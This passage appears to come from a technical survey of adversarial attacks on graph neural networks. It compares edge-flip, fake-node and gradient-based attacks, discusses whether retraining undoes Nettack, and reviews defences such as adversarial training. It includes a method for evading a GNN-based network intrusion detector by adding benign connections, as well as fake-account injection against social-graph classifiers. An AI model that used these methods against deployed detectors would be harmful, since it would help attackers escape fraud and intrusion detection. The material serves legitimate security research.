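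Node classification has no such exact check, so the rules were much stricter: the attacker could delete only one edge, within two steps of the target node. The attacked model was a GCN, and each figure below is the percentage of test nodes it classified correctly when each node was attacked separately with its own deletion. Finance is a graph of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, and the task is to spot abnormal transactions.

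| Deletion | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 88.7 |
| Random | 67.6 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| GradArgmax | 63.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 86.3 |
| GeneticAlg | 63.7 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| RL-S2V | 62.7 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 85.4 |
| Best possible | 62.5 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 85.2 |

RL-S2V came within one percentage point of the best possible deletion on every graph. But there were so few edges that trying them all takes little compute, so the table is better evidence that GCNs are fragile than that an attacker needs reinforcement learning. RL-S2V also faced a harder test on new nodes that it could not query, where it did between 55% and 93% of the damage that the best deletion would have done.

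Dai and colleagues report that two changes would reduce accuracy to 60% or lower. They ruled out a second change because most nodes have few links, and deleting two might change a node's correct label.

The ban on adding edges also matters. Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, attribute the modest effect to it. When they used a gradient to choose one edge to add or remove anywhere in the graph, a GCN's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 29.7% on Cora and from 68.5% to 11.9% on Citeseer. Nettack fooled far fewer targets with a single edge in the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, so the effect of one edge depends a good deal on the set-up.

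### Fake nodes

To change a link between two existing accounts on a social network, an attacker would usually have to break into one of them. Registering new accounts is much easier. Wang and colleagues model this by leaving the original matrices $A$ and $X$ untouched and adding rows and columns for the fake nodes:

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & B^\top \\ B & C \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{fake}} \end{bmatrix}.$$

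Here $B$ holds the links between fake and real nodes, and $C$ those among the fake nodes. The fake nodes start with no links to other nodes and no features. In each round, the Greedy attack adds the link with the largest gradient and the feature with the largest gradient. The quantity it tries to raise is

$$J = \sum_{i \in S} \Big(\max_c s_{ic} - s_{i,c_i}\Big),$$

where $S$ is the set of targets, $s_{ic}$ is the GCN's score for node $i$ and class $c$, and $c_i$ is the node's true class. Taken literally, this formula has a flaw. While the GCN still classifies a node correctly, the true class is also the maximum, so the node's term is zero and has no gradient to follow. Taking the maximum over the wrong classes only, as Nettack does, would fix this.

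Three fake nodes with about five links each reduced accuracy on single targets to 8% on Cora and 9% on Citeseer. Wang and colleagues then attacked 100 nodes at once, adding 2.5% fake nodes with an average of ten links each. Accuracy fell from 81% to 3% on Cora and from 73% to 4% on Citeseer, while random fake nodes barely reduced it. However, on Cora this meant adding about 68 fake nodes and 680 links. If all the links went to the targets, each target would gain almost seven, in a graph where the average paper has four.

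A fake account with an absurd combination of features would be easy to spot. The Greedy-GAN attack therefore adds a discriminator, a small neural network that learns to tell the features of fake nodes from those of real ones. (The name refers to generative adversarial networks, which pit two networks against each other in the same way.) The attack solves

$$\max_{B,\,C,\,X_{\text{fake}}}\ \min_D\ \big(J + \lambda\, L_D\big),$$

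where $L_D$ is the error of the discriminator $D$. The discriminator tries to lower its error, while the attacker tries to raise both this error and the damage to the GCN. The attacker makes 100 rounds of changes, then the discriminator gets ten rounds of training, and the cycle repeats. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on realism.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, Greedy-GAN left the GCN with an accuracy of 9% on Cora and 3% on Citeseer, about as low as without the discriminator. The fake features also became harder to recognise. The F1 score of a separate detector, which would be 1 if it caught every fake node without a false alarm, fell from 0.67 to 0.47 on Cora and from 0.77 to 0.65 on Citeseer. Making the features more realistic did little to weaken the attack until $\lambda$ became extreme. In one series of tests on Cora, accuracy stayed at 8% or below up to $\lambda = 10$ and reached 33% only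 at $\lambda = 1000$. But the discriminator examines only features, so a fake node with plausible words might still be detectable from its links.

The attack also worked on GraphSAGE, a GNN that samples some of each node's neighbours instead of using them all. On a Reddit graph of 232,965 nodes, altering existing edges lowered accuracy on single targets only from 98% to 95%, whereas adding fake nodes lowered it to 7%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Reddit's features, which are continuous numbers and so give an attacker more choice in setting a fake node's features than zeros and ones would.

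*Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes an even smaller attack, which adds one fake node with one edge at test time. It reports success on 100%, 98.6% and 95.0% of nodes in three datasets.

### Treating edges as probabilities

Nettack, GradArgmax and the Greedy attack all commit to one change at a time. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted to graphs, adjusts all the possible changes together:

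1. Give every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping the edge between them.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to all these probabilities, and move each one a step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the probabilities now add up to more than the budget $\Delta$, subtract the same amount $\mu$ from each and set any negative result to zero and any result above one to one. Choose $\mu$ so that they add up to exactly $\Delta$. This step is the projection.
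4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 200 times.
5. Draw 20 random graphs, flipping each pair with its final probability. Discard the graphs that exceed the budget and keep the most damaging of the rest.

Suppose the budget is one edge, and three pairs have the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 after a gradient step, for a total of 1.7. Subtracting $\mu = 0.25$ gives 0.65, 0.35 and −0.05, and setting the negative value to zero brings the total to 1. The budget now holds on average, but a random draw would still flip both remaining pairs with probability $0.65 \times 0.35$, or about 23%, so the last step has to check each draw against the budget.

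The search passes through graphs with fractional edges, which real graphs don't have, and its gradients can be misleading. But the attacker tests the final candidates as real graphs on the real model, so a misleading gradient can waste effort without making a failed attack look successful.

With 5% of edges changed, PGD raised a fixed GCN's error rate from 18.2% to 28.0% on Cora and from 28.9% to 36.0% on Citeseer. A greedy attack raised it to 25.2% and 34.6%. PGD lowered accuracy on Cora by 9.8 percentage points, the same as RL-S2V, but the results aren't directly comparable because RL-S2V could make a separate deletion for each of 1,000 test nodes, whereas PGD's result came from a single graph with about 270 changed edges.

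### Attacks that fit in memory

PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes, which takes about 20 GB for PubMed according to *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021). For Products, a graph of 2.4 million nodes, storing every entry of the adjacency matrix alone would take 24 TB.

PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent) considers only a random block of node pairs at a time. It takes a gradient step and a projection within the block, as PGD does, then keeps the pairs with a substantial probability and replaces the others with new random pairs. If more than half of the pairs have a probability above zero, it drops the weakest so that at least half the block is always new. After a set number of rounds, it stops replacing pairs, fine-tunes the probabilities, and samples a graph. Memory use beyond that of the GNN itself depends on the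 size of the block instead of the number of possible edges.

In a large graph, PR-BCD never includes most node pairs in a block, but this did little to weaken the attack. On Cora-ML, with 10% of edges changed, PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while PGD, which searches all pairs, reduced it to 66.2%. Many different sets of edges must therefore do similar damage. Erdogan and colleagues later used PR-BCD for poisoning too.

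Geisler and colleagues also found that global attacks had been wasting their budgets. The usual cross-entropy loss keeps growing as a wrong prediction gets worse, so an attacker who maximises it spends many edges on nodes that the model already misclassifies. They propose the loss

$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c \neq c_i} s_{ic} - s_{i,c_i}\Big),$$

which is steepest where the true class and the best wrong class are level, and flattens out on both sides. The attack then concentrates on nodes that are close to flipping. On common datasets, better losses of this kind could double the strength of an attack.

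On Products, changing about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a network that ignores the graph. This is a large attack in absolute terms, since 2% of that graph's edges is more than a million. Geisler and colleagues used small budgets to attack single nodes in a citation graph of 111 million papers. Against an undefended model, these attacks succeeded in about 90% of cases when the attacker could change a quarter as many edges as the target had.

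### Graph transformers and foundation models

In a graph transformer, each node can use information from every other node, not only its neighbours. Information about the edges reaches the model partly through positional encodings, which describe a node's place in the graph, for example by its distance from other nodes. These distances change in jumps, such as from 3 to 2 when a new edge creates a shortcut, so they provide no gradient for PGD and PR-BCD to follow.

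Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, replaced such parts with continuous versions that match the originals on real graphs. One of their five models, Graphormer, learns a separate vector for each degree. During the attack, a node with a fractional degree of 2.4 gets 60% of the vector for degree 2 plus 40% of the vector for degree 3. PR-BCD can then attack the model directly.

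In one test, the models detected fake news from the tree of users who retweeted it, and the attacker could add retweets by other existing users. Adding 2% more edges could halve a transformer's accuracy. A GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers, although one transformer, SAN, was surprisingly robust. On another task, assigning nodes to clusters, the transformers withstood small attacks better than the older GNNs did. These results don't support a general ranking of the architectures.

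Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, attacked six graph foundation models, which are pretrained to work on graphs from many different fields. The attacker had no access to training. For three of the six, changing the input made more than half of the correct predictions wrong on at least one dataset. The most fragile, GraphAny, lost half its accuracy when the attacker changed about four features per node. In two others, OFA and ZeroG, the attacker reworded the description of a class, which affected every node's score for that class.

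Edge changes did less damage. On OpenGraph, altering a tenth of the edges reduced the number of correct predictions by only 15%. Kumar and Mishra attribute this to a mathematical property of how the model encodes the graph, not to real robustness. When they perturbed the encoding directly, it was unusually fragile.

A similar caution applies to *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026), whose model retrieves relevant nodes from across the graph instead of relying on neighbours. Under an edge attack called SGA, the model kept accuracies between 57% and 85% on four datasets, while an ordinary GCN's accuracy collapsed. But SGA computes its changes on a linear surrogate much like Nettack's. An attack that accounted for the retrieval step might do better, as happened with most of the transformers.

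### Attacks from a distance and across models

Finkelshtein and colleagues compared direct and indirect attacks by letting the attacker change the features of only one node and measuring how a fixed two-layer GCN's accuracy on the targets depended on where that node was.

| Node whose features change | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 |
| Random node in reach, but not a neighbour | 76.5 | 61.2 | 75.5 |
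| Random node in reach | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 |
| Neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2 | 34.5 | 66.0 |
| The target itself | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 |

We would expect this order from the GCN's formula, since influence fades with distance and a neighbour with few links has a large weight. Even a random paper two citations away could flip some predictions. However, the attacker could make many changes to a single node. On Cora and Citeseer, it could alter almost as many words as an average paper contains.

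Perturbations also transfer between models, though not equally well. Geisler and colleagues used an ordinary GCN to compute changes to 10% of Cora-ML's edges, then tested other models on the altered graph. RGCN was designed to be robust, but its accuracy fell from 81.9% to 66.4%, almost as far as the GCN's. A model that replaces the weighted sum with a kind of median fell only from 82.4% to 75.2%. Foth and colleagues found that perturbations made for one transformer usually worked better on another transformer than those made for a GCN did.

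These test-time results don't show what would happen if someone trained a model on the altered graph. Training might adapt the weights to the attacker's edges, or those edges might corrupt the weights and cause further errors. Dai and colleagues never retrained a model on an attacked graph. They retrained only to test a defence that dropped random edges during training, which reduced the attacks' success rate by about one percentage point.

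Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that the best edges for attacking a fixed model may not be the best for poisoning. They compared Zügner and Günnemann's Meta-Self, an attack that accounts for retraining, with a variant that ignores it. On a fixed GCN for Cora, the variant raised the error rate to 25.2%, while Meta-Self raised it to only 22.7%.

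## Three views of what these attacks are

Nettack computes its changes against one set of weights, and Zügner and colleagues then measure the damage on a model with different weights. People have disagreed since 2018 about whether this is a test-time attack or a poisoning attack, partly because they define "poisoning" differently and partly because they disagree about how graph models work in practice.

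### Test nodes as training data

In the transductive setting, no new node arrives after training, so there is no natural moment for a test-time attack. Zügner and colleagues conclude that attacks on a model with fixed weights are "not realistic" in this setting. An attacker who wants a paper misclassified has to change the graph before training, and the model learns from the changed graph.

This argument applies even if the attacker never touches a labelled node, because the training loss also depends on nearby nodes. But under the GCN's formula, flipping an edge does not change the training loss if both ends of the edge are more than two steps from every labelled node. Retraining from the same starting weights then produces the same model, and the attack works as it would on fixed weights. Such edges were probably uncommon in the tests of Nettack, where a fifth of the nodes had labels, but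 they would be more common in a graph with fewer labels.

Zügner and colleagues also argue that the standard division between test-time and poisoning attacks fits graphs poorly. To make a fixed model misclassify a photograph, an attacker has to alter that photograph, and can use other photographs only by poisoning the training set. In a graph, changing one node can alter the prediction for another even when the model's weights are fixed.

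If poisoning is the realistic threat, the attacker should ideally choose changes by their effect after training. Earlier work on continuous data solved similar problems by replacing the training step with mathematical conditions that the trained model must satisfy. Zügner and colleagues rule this out for a GCN, so Nettack attacks a surrogate model instead. Because the final model differs from the surrogate, they regard training it on the changed graph as a test of whether the attack transfers.

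Testing an attack on a retrained model is also stricter than testing it on fixed weights. In the slides for a 2018 conference talk, Zügner and colleagues point out that retraining can restore the correct predictions, and they measure a realistic attack by the damage that remains afterwards. They conclude that the surrogate was a good enough approximation, because the retrained GCNs still misclassified almost every target of a direct attack.

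### How the attacker chooses the changes

Liu and colleagues classify the attacks by how the attacker computes the changes. They object that the attacks on GCNs by Dai and colleagues, Zügner and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all assume a model that is "learned and fixed". They acknowledge that Zügner and colleagues ran some poisoning experiments, but the perturbations came from a test-time attack whose algorithm does not deal with training.

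This objection has merit, because an edge can affect a prediction in two ways. The model uses the edge when it makes the prediction, and training on the edge also changes the weights. Nettack calculates only the first effect, using the old weights.

Suppose a target's classification margin is 1.00 and the attacker can add one of two edges, $p$ or $q$:

| Edge added | Margin with the old weights | Effect of retraining | Margin after retraining |
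|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | −0.35 | +0.50 | 0.15 |
| $q$ | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 |

Nettack would choose $p$, which does more damage to the fixed model, but after retraining, the model would classify the target correctly again. An attacker who took training into account would choose $q$ and succeed. These invented numbers show only that the two problems can have different solutions. How often they do on real graphs has to be measured.

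Zügner and Günnemann, two of the three people behind Nettack, described it in similar terms in 2019, writing that it covers both test-time and training-time attacks but avoids the bilevel problem by using a static surrogate. Cho-Jui Hsieh, who co-wrote the paper with Liu, had also co-written the fake-node attack, so the label "test-time attack" was not a dismissal of other people's work.

Liu and colleagues don't answer the argument that test nodes take part in training. They also describe data poisoning as something that happens before the victim trains a model, and Nettack followed by retraining fits that description. Part of the explanation may be that they use "training data" more narrowly. Their own attack targets label propagation, an older method that spreads known labels to similar examples. The attack changes only the labels or features of labelled examples, which they call the training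 data. By that definition, an attacker who changes an unlabelled paper hasn't changed the training data.

### Deployed models that meet new nodes

Neither argument has much bearing on a model that stays in use while its graph grows. Gosch and colleagues, including Zügner and Günnemann, argue that robustness to test-time attacks matters most when the data can change naturally after training. An attacker can then make some of the changes, and the operator can't ignore all new data because most of it is genuine.

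An intrusion detector for a company's computer network fits this description. Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025) studied one called E-GraphSAGE in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*. Each endpoint in the network is a node, and each flow of traffic between two endpoints is an edge. The GNN classifies each edge as benign or malicious, using features such as the flow's duration and number of bytes. The model is inductive, so it can process endpoints that were absent during training.

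The attacker in this study has taken over a machine inside the network and wants to use it without raising an alarm. They can't access the training data or see the detector's predictions. They can't edit the graph directly, but any traffic they send adds edges to it.

On unaltered traffic, the detector caught all the activity of a botnet called Menti. Galli and colleagues then had the compromised machines open one to 20 extra benign connections to random machines. The detection rate fell to 2.7%, averaged over these attacks.

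To make the detector more robust, they trained it for 100 rounds on clean traffic, then for another 100 with altered copies of benign flows mixed in and attached to endpoints with few connections. The average detection rate under attack rose to 92.6%, and the detector still caught everything on unaltered traffic. Menti was the most favourable case, though, and none of the improved detectors caught every attack. Adding nodes was much less effective for the attacker than adding edges, and reduced detection only when more than 100 were added.

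The attacker succeeds as soon as the deployed detector misses the malicious traffic, whether or not anyone retrains it later, so the objection that fixed models are unrealistic is weak here. But if the company retrains the detector on recorded traffic, the attacker's added connections may become training data, and the same action could then poison the next model.

Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, argue that test-time attacks are also easier to launch. On a social network such as Facebook, an attacker can create bots that send friend requests to selected users, which they consider easier than getting access to the model Facebook trains. But poisoning a graph doesn't require such access. If Facebook trains its next model on the current network, the bots' friendships will be part of the training data.

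### How a model can pass a test from memory

A realistic threat still needs a suitable test. Gosch and colleagues show what can go wrong by examining adversarial training, a defence in which the model learns from attacked graphs. In each round, the defender attacks the current model and then adjusts the weights to reduce its loss on the attacked graph. This approximates a solution to

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big).$$

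The aim is a model that makes few errors on the test nodes, whichever permitted graph the attacker chooses. In the transductive setting, a model can achieve this by storing the clean graph and using it for every prediction, as described earlier. Gosch and colleagues prove that no other model can do better. Let $E(f)$ be the number of test nodes that a model $f$ misclassifies on the clean graph, and $E_{\text{adv}}(f)$ the largest number that it misclassifies on any permitted graph. The attacker may leave the graph alone, so $E_{\text{adv}}(f)$ is at least $E(f)$. Now take a model $f^*$ that makes as few errors as possible on the clean graph, and let $\tilde f^*$ be the same model with the stored graph. For every model $f$,

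$$E_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f^*) = E(f^*) \le E(f) \le E_{\text{adv}}(f).$$

The stored graph therefore gives an optimal solution to the problem adversarial training is meant to solve, even though the model was never trained on an attacked graph.

No one would deploy such a model, but Gosch and colleagues found that ordinary training can have a similar result. Earlier work usually combined adversarial training with self-training, in which the experimenter trains one model normally and uses it to predict the missing labels on the clean graph. A second model then learns from these predictions as if they were true labels. In a transductive experiment, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model has already learned a predicted label for every test node.

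On Cora, most of the robustness that earlier work had credited to adversarial training came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to self-training made a GCN only slightly more robust, and adversarial training on its own could make it less robust.

Gosch and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPRGNN, a GNN that can adjust how much it relies on the links. An ordinary neural network first turns each node's features into a row of class scores, without using the graph. If $H$ is the matrix of these rows, GPRGNN computes

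$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10} \gamma_k \hat A^k H\Big).$$

Training adjusts the $\gamma_k$ along with the other weights. The term with $k=0$ contains only a node's own scores, so a model with $\gamma_0 = 1$ and all the other $\gamma_k$ at zero ignores the links. After self-training and adversarial training against a very strong attacker, GPRGNN kept almost the same accuracy on Cora under severe attacks. It had learned to behave much like a network without a graph and had memorised the label that went with each node's features. A GCN can't turn off its links, and its accuracy fell rapidly.

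In the inductive setting, the new nodes' clean links are not in the training data, so the model cannot memorize them. Gosch and colleagues kept the test nodes out of training and gave the attacker a budget of 25% of the edges, with changes at each node capped at half its number of links. The accuracies on Citeseer were as follows.

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean graph (%) | Attacked graph (%) |
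|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | No | 72.0 | 45.3 |
| GCN | Yes | 71.8 | 56.2 |
| GPRGNN | No | 74.2 | 50.8 |
| GPRGNN | Yes | 73.7 | 70.1 |

Adversarial training therefore does work, and works much better on a model that can adjust how it uses the links. The transductive experiments could not separate this effect from memorization. Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier works on adversarial training for GNNs, all transductive, and recommend the inductive setting for research on test-time attacks in general.

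*EvA* follows this advice and adds that, even in the inductive setting, a defender could remember the training part of the graph and undo any change between two training nodes. The attack therefore concentrates on edges that touch at least one test node.

Gosch and colleagues agree with the original Nettack paper that a fixed model is a poor match for the transductive setting. The Nettack paper keeps the same nodes and retrains the model after the attack, but Gosch and colleagues keep the weights fixed and add new nodes.

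### Two definitions of poisoning

Zügner and colleagues define poisoning by timing, so an attack counts as poisoning if the model is trained after it. When Liu and colleagues dismiss the retraining experiments, they define poisoning by computation, so the attacker must also have designed the changes for their effect on training. Some experiments therefore count as poisoning under the first definition but not the second. The table includes Metattack, a poisoning attack published by Zügner and Günnemann in 2019 that accounts for training when it chooses edges.

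| Experiment | By timing | By computation |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack, model keeps its old weights | Test-time | Test-time |
| Nettack, model retrained afterwards | Poisoning | Test-time |
| Metattack, model retrained afterwards | Poisoning | Poisoning |
| Metattack, model keeps its old weights | Test-time | Poisoning |

Xu and colleagues ran an experiment of the kind in the last row when they tested Meta-Self, a version of Metattack, on a fixed GCN.

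Sharma and colleagues list ten works as poisoning attacks and ten as evasion attacks, with the Nettack paper in both lists. Nettack fits both when attacks are classified by timing, since Zügner and colleagues tested it with and without retraining, but it belongs only in the evasion list when they are classified by computation.

Some attacks don't fit the definition by computation at all. GRAND, the attack that Sharma and colleagues propose, uses neither a victim model's weights nor its training. It looks for edge changes that replace as much of the target's neighbourhood as possible, measured by

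$$\delta = 1 - \frac{|\mathcal N \cap \mathcal N'|}{|\mathcal N \cup \mathcal N'|},$$

where $\mathcal N$ and $\mathcal N'$ are the sets of nodes within a few steps of the target before and after the attack. If the two sets have two nodes in common and eight nodes altogether, the distortion is 0.75. The intrusion attack is simpler still, since the attacker just contacts random machines. Timing classifies both easily. GRAND's edges are a test-time attack if the model keeps its weights and a poisoning attack if it trains on them.

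Timing is therefore the better way to classify experiments, because a reader only needs to know whether the experimenter retrained the model. The attack's computation matters for comparing algorithms, and the term "training-aware" can describe it without giving "poisoning" a second meaning. In these terms, Nettack followed by retraining is a poisoning attack that is not training-aware, so Zügner and colleagues are right about the experiment and Liu and colleagues about the algorithm.

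### The attacks that Liu and colleagues left out

Liu and colleagues describe the three attacks on GCNs as the only related work on attacking semi-supervised models, which learn from both labelled and unlabelled data, and their own paper as the first on poisoning graph-based semi-supervised learning. The second claim holds for label propagation, but both are too broad. Metattack, which had appeared earlier the same year, in February 2019, poisons a GCN, and Kipf and Welling had introduced GCNs as a method for semi-supervised classification. Liu and colleagues also suggest poisoning deep semi-supervised models as future work, although this work had already begun.

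Poisoning attacks on a different kind of graph model, the node embedding, also appeared in 2018. A node embedding gives each node a short row of numbers, which other programs can use to classify nodes or predict missing links. Methods such as DeepWalk learn these rows from the links alone, without labels. In September, *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018) presented an attack on DeepWalk. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) followed in October, with an attack that adds or removes edges to disrupt link prediction. These models are unsupervised, so the attacks fall outside Liu and colleagues' literal claim, but they show that researchers had started to attack the training of graph models.

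The attack of Bojchevski and Günnemann counts as poisoning under both definitions. They had to find edges that would make the embedding worse after training, which is a bilevel problem. But DeepWalk has a useful mathematical property. Under certain assumptions, training it amounts to approximating a matrix computed from the graph, and the loss of the best possible embedding with $K$ numbers per node is

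$$\mathcal L = \sqrt{\sigma_{K+1}^2 + \sigma_{K+2}^2 + \dots + \sigma_N^2}.$$

The $\sigma$ are the matrix's singular values, sorted from largest to smallest, and each measures the strength of one pattern in the matrix. The embedding keeps the $K$ strongest patterns, and the loss measures the rest. The attacker can therefore work out how good the trained embedding would be without training it.

Recomputing all these values for every possible edge would still take too long, so Bojchevski and Günnemann estimate how one flip changes them. The estimate uses the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the graph, from which they can bound the singular values of a simplified version of the matrix. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the entries for nodes $i$ and $j$ in the eigenvector that belongs to $\lambda$, flipping the edge between them changes $\lambda$ by about

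$$\pm\big(2u_i u_j - \lambda(u_i^2 + u_j^2)\big),$$

with a plus sign for an added edge and a minus sign for a removed one. The attacker scores a random sample of possible new edges and nearly all existing edges this way, and flips those with the highest estimated loss. The method is still an approximation, but it approximates the loss after training, whereas Nettack uses the loss of a model trained before the attack. It doesn't carry over directly to a GCN, for which no comparable formula gives the result of training.

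### The questions of fact

Whether Nettack's shortcut is a good one depends on how often retraining undoes the damage, and clearer definitions don't settle that. If the retrained model nearly always makes the same mistake, the surrogate is a fair approximation, as Zügner and colleagues maintain. But if the model often recovers, results on fixed weights exaggerate the danger to anyone who retrains.

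Even a test-time attack that still works after the model is retrained may be weaker than one designed to account for training. Testing this means giving both attacks the same budget, retraining a model on each changed graph, and comparing the errors. The distinction that Liu and colleagues draw matters in practice only if the training-aware attack does clearly more damage.

A model trained on a changed graph normally uses the same graph to make its predictions, so its errors could come from bad weights or from the attacker's edges in its input. Testing the trained model on the clean graph would separate these two causes. If its accuracy recovered, the attack would have worked mainly as a test-time attack, even though the model was trained on the changed graph.

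Finally, how much test-time attacks matter depends on how operators use their models. Someone who classifies a closed archive once has no reason to worry about changes after training. A company that trains a detector and leaves it running for weeks has reason to worry, and one that retrains it every night on new traffic may have to consider both test-time attacks and poisoning.

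## Attacks on one node: does retraining undo them?

To test whether Nettack's changes still cause misclassification after retraining, Zügner and colleagues trained new GCNs on the altered graphs and averaged the results over ten runs. They used the 40 targets per split described earlier and again set the budget at the target's number of links plus two. The table gives the percentage of targets that the retrained GCNs classified correctly.

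| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Nettack, direct | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gradient, direct | 3 | 7 | 41 |
| Random, direct | 61 | 60 | 36 |
| Nettack, indirect | 67 | 62 | 86 |

Retraining almost never undid a direct attack. The first row is the baseline for the others, and it shows that a GCN trained on the clean graph gets 7% to 12% of the same targets wrong without any attack. Zügner and colleagues had picked nodes that the surrogate classified correctly, which doesn't guarantee that a GCN will, and a quarter of the targets were the ones with the narrowest margins.

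The random attack links the target to random nodes of other classes. On PolBlogs it did more damage than the gradient attack, perhaps because that graph has only two classes, so every random edge pushes the target towards the same wrong class. On Cora-ML, the random edges are spread across six wrong classes, so their effects partly offset each other.

The attacks can also work when the retrained model isn't a GCN. Zügner and colleagues trained a Column Network, another kind of GNN, and DeepWalk, which learns node embeddings from links alone. After a direct attack, the Column Network classified 17% of the targets correctly in Cora-ML, 20% in Citeseer and 47% in PolBlogs. DeepWalk classified 2%, 1% and 6% correctly. The indirect attack transferred less reliably. On PolBlogs, it raised DeepWalk's accuracy on the targets from 63% on the clean graph to 91%.

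In another test, the attacker saw only part of Cora-ML. Zügner and colleagues started from the target and added its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until the subgraph reached the desired size. Nettack trained its surrogate and chose its changes on this subgraph. The researchers then copied the changes to the full graph and trained a GCN on it. A direct attack still did considerable damage when the attacker saw 10% of the graph, or about 280 papers. An indirect attack needed 75% of the graph and more changes.

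### Why direct attacks survive

Retraining can adapt the model to the attacker's edges, but it doesn't push the weights towards classifying the target correctly. The training loss has one term for each labelled node, and the target has no label, so misclassifying it doesn't raise the loss.

The attacker's edges do affect the loss of labelled nodes nearby. Let $\ell_v = -\ln Z_{v,c_v}$ be the loss of labelled node $v$, and let $S$ be the set of labelled nodes whose loss depends on the changes. If retraining ends close to the old weights $\theta_0$, the shift is approximately

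$$\theta^* - \theta_0 \approx -H^{-1} \sum_{v \in S} \big(\nabla \ell_v(\hat G) - \nabla \ell_v(G)\big),$$

where the gradients are with respect to the weights, at $\theta_0$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The sum covers only the nodes in $S$, whereas $H$ adds up contributions from every labelled node. On Cora-ML, the training set had 281 nodes. A handful of changes around one paper reaches a minority of them, and most of those only slightly, since the altered paper is one of many in their neighbourhoods. The weights therefore tend to move little, and the edges keep most of the effect that Nettack calculated for them.

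The approximation fails if training starts from new random weights and ends at very different ones. But the new model still has to classify the same labelled papers from the same words. It will probably learn to associate terms from probability theory with probabilistic models, so an edge from a paper full of those terms will still shift the target's prediction toward that class. This would also explain why the attack transfers to a Column Network, and why a surrogate trained on a tenth of the graph is good enough.

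Indirect attacks affect the target less because their influence has to pass through a neighbour. They usually leave the target's margin closer to zero, so a small shift in the weights during retraining can correct the prediction. Direct attacks with this budget can remove all of the target's original links, which retraining cannot restore.

### Smaller budgets

That budget leaves open whether a single-edge attack would also survive retraining. The benchmark that Ngo and colleagues published in May 2026 covers budgets of one to five edges and compares seven attacks on six graphs. It took over 453,000 training runs, most of them to tune the models. They tested each attack on 50 targets in each of five random splits, repeated this three times, and trained on 10% of the nodes. The undefended models were a GCN, GraphSAGE, and GIN and PNA, two GNNs that combine a node's neighbours in other ways.

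On the three homophilous graphs, one change by Nettack made these four models misclassify an average of 27.76% of the targets with their weights fixed, and 32.48% after retraining. That is an increase of 4.72 percentage points, or about 17% in relative terms, although Ngo and colleagues call it a relative increase of 4.72%. Averaged over all five budgets, the misclassification rate was 49.1% with fixed weights and 53.6% after retraining. So retraining didn't undo the attack here either, and if anything made it slightly more effective.

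The increase came from two of the three graphs. On Cora, Nettack's average rate rose from 26.7% to 32.6%, and on Citeseer from 26.1% to 34.8%, but on PubMed it fell from 31.0% to 30.1%. The next table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified after one change, first with fixed weights and then after retraining. The naive attack in the last row is a mostly random baseline that Ngo and colleagues included.

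| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6 → 33.5 | 28.1 → 36.4 | 33.7 → 34.1 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 → 32.8 | 34.5 → 34.3 | 29.6 → 29.6 |
| FGA | 27.9 → 30.0 | 25.5 → 31.9 | 35.6 → 35.3 |
| Naive | 13.2 → 15.5 | 15.2 → 16.3 | 10.9 → 9.7 |

On the much larger OGB-arXiv, retraining made no difference to the strongest attack, SGA, which searches a small subgraph around the target. SGA fooled the GCN on 36.7% of targets with one edge and 58.7% with five, both before and after retraining.

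### A missing control

The rise on Cora and Citeseer doesn't establish that Nettack's edges also corrupt the weights, because the benchmark never retrains a model on the clean graph. Ngo and colleagues choose only targets that the first model classifies correctly on that graph. A second model, trained on the same clean graph from a different random start, would probably misclassify a few of them. If a model retrained after an attack makes errors for this reason, the benchmark still counts them as successes for the attacker.

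The size of this effect seems to vary a great deal. On the Chameleon graph, GIN's error rate rose by 14 to 22 percentage points after retraining for all seven attacks, including the naive one. Nettack had fooled the fixed model on just 4.0% of the targets, yet the retrained model misclassified 20.4%. One poorly chosen edge in a graph with 36,101 edges is unlikely to have poisoned the training that badly. More plausibly, GIN learns something rather different each time it is trained on this graph.

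For the GCN on citation networks, chance probably plays a smaller part. After retraining, the naive attack's rate changed by only 2.3, 1.1 and −1.2 points, while Nettack's rose by 8.3 points on Citeseer. Some of Nettack's gain there may therefore be real poisoning, even though Nettack wasn't designed for it. Measuring how much would require the missing runs on the clean graph.

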